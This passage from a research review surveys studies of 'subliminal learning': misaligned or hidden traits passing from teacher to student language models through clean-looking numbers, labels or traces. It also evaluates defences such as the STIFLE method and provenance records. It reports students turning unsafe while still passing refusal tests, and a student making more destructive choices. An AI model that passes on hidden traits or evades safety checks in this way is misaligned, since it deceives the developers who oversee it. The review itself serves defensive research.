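Transfer to Qwen students grew steadily as the teacher got worse. Transfer to Llama students stayed low for longer. One gave harmful answers to only 5% of prompts when its teacher did so on 45%, but another reached 25% when its teacher reached 94%. The researchers didn't test a teacher altered in a random direction, so general damage to the teacher could explain part of the effect. They also didn't filter the harmless answers for tone. A teacher that can't refuse may drop its usual warnings, and the student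 could have copied that visible habit.

Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only numbers. They instructed their teacher to be evil. Its students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of 300 questions after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. When asked for something plainly harmful, the students opened with a refusal about as often as before, so a standard refusal test would have missed the unsafe behavior. In a separate test with preferences, the researchers fixed the total number of training rows at 60,000, and transfer rose with the number of different examples.

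All three studies used LoRA, so they can't rule out that the effect depends on it. Sensitivity to rank and settings could also explain why the size of the effect varies so much between models and runs. But each control student was trained in the same way as the student it was compared with, so LoRA alone can't explain the gaps between them. LoRA also doesn't explain why transfer grew with more varied data when the training recipe stayed fixed. Dang and colleagues also found transfer in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had seen almost none, though the plans were much closer to the test tasks than numbers are to animals.

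More complicated traits can pass through clean data too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control stayed at 26.6%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. These students were also trained with LoRA. Some effects were weak or absent unless the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of from its text alone.

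### Labels, attributes and traces

None of these experiments used safety annotation, so their results apply to it only by inference. Whether traits pass through may depend partly on how much information the teacher adds to each item. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" carries at most one bit. DT-Guard's three intents, nine risk categories and three verdicts allow 81 combinations, or about 6 bits. A trace of 260 tokens can carry hundreds of bits.

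A teacher can pass on a hidden trait even when it only chooses among the student's own outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge built on the same model and told to love a certain animal picked the best and worst list. Preference training on these pairs increased the student's liking for the animal, and swapping the labels decreased it, though the results were weak for pandas. The researchers count this as one bit per example, but choosing a best and a worst from five can carry about 4.3 bits. Their judge ranked the lists by how much the instruction raised their probability, which is a finer signal than a teacher would give if asked for a verdict in words.

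| What the teacher writes | Nearest evidence | Likely risk with a shared base (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | Magistrali and colleagues' preference labels | Small per item, but it could build up over many items |
| Intent, type of harm and verdict | None directly | Somewhat larger, though the labels depend heavily on the text |
| Long trace | Traces in the work of Cloud and colleagues and of Egan and colleagues | Largest |

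In a pipeline such as DT-Guard, the risk from verdicts should be even smaller. Where the teacher agrees with the dataset's original label, the student would have seen that label anyway, so only the changed labels and any filtering can carry a signal from the teacher. A teacher's bias can also cause labeling errors that people could find by checking a random sample. For example, a teacher that excuses fraud will label some fraudulent requests "safe".

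Letting a teacher select examples is not necessarily safer than letting it write them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model picked preference pairs from an existing dataset. The pairs looked unrelated to the model's instructions, but training on them produced the behaviour those instructions described, even in students built on other models.

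### How much a different base helps

The claim that teacher and student must share a base model now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues trained small students on numbers from many teachers and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97% of cases when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those cases. It happened in 19% of cases, with a median gain of 0.8 points, when the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order. With two different architectures, it happened in 14% of cases, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A few gains between different models were much larger, but the largest often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

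In the larger models, too, transfer is weaker but still possible when the teacher and student have different base models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, and a Gemma student trained on 100,000 of its number lists then ranked "GPT" as its own most likely identity. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a Llama teacher raised the rate of destructive choices in a Qwen student from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of three runs fell well below the starting rate.

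Developers face a trade-off because data that a student writes itself tends to damage its reasoning less, but a teacher with the same base is also the most likely to pass on a hidden trait. A model that teaches itself can't add a trait it already has, but it may write the data under instructions that change its behavior. ThinkSafe tells the model to refuse, and OpenAI shows it a safety policy. Both remove that text before training, just as the owl experiment removed its instructions. Such instructions might therefore pass on more than the developer intended, and the same process might explain part of why these methods work. No one has tested either possibility on safety data.

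### Finding a trait nobody has named

Most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed STIFLE, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, it should change all the copies in much the same way, while the skills the copies learn should vary with the task.

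The method averages the changes in weights, $\bar\Delta$, and then plays down directions in which the copies differ:

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert},$$

where $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose a trait shifts every copy by about 1 unit with a variance of 0.01, and a skill shifts them by 5 units on average with a variance of 6.25. The average change points mostly at the skill. Dividing each shift by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

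Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a student trained on a tenth dataset. In the results they highlight, the student lost the learned preference but kept its performance on the task. Pushing the weights much further along the same line made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so reading such answers could reveal an unknown trait.

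The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. It would probably also pick up any other habit the teacher shows in every task, such as using bulleted lists, so a person has to interpret the result. The researchers didn't test traits that appear only under certain conditions, and the method may miss them. A developer with one safety dataset in one format would also need the teacher to write several more.

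### Records and controls

A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote or labelled each item. Dang et al. and Dong et al. both recommend tracking where training data came from. The record should include the model's version, its instructions at the time and the share of its output that filters removed. If the teacher later turns out to have a fault, the developer can find its items, remove them and retrain the student. Da Cruz Filho et al. already recorded a licence for every row of their data, so adding the teacher's name would take little extra work.

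The developer can also choose a teacher with a different base, at least for long traces. This can be hard because companies often don't disclose what their models were built from. Cloud and colleagues, for example, could only infer that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shared a checkpoint. A different base doesn't protect against wrong labels or faint clues in the text. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that such clues explain why some preferences pass between model families through ordinary written answers.

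The experiments also suggest a direct test, in which the developer trains a second student on the same prompts with answers from a teacher believed to be sound, then compares the two students on ambiguous requests unlike the training data. The test should use the full dataset, because a smaller pilot can understate the problem. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the unsafe rate after 10,000 examples was less than a third of the rate after 40,000.
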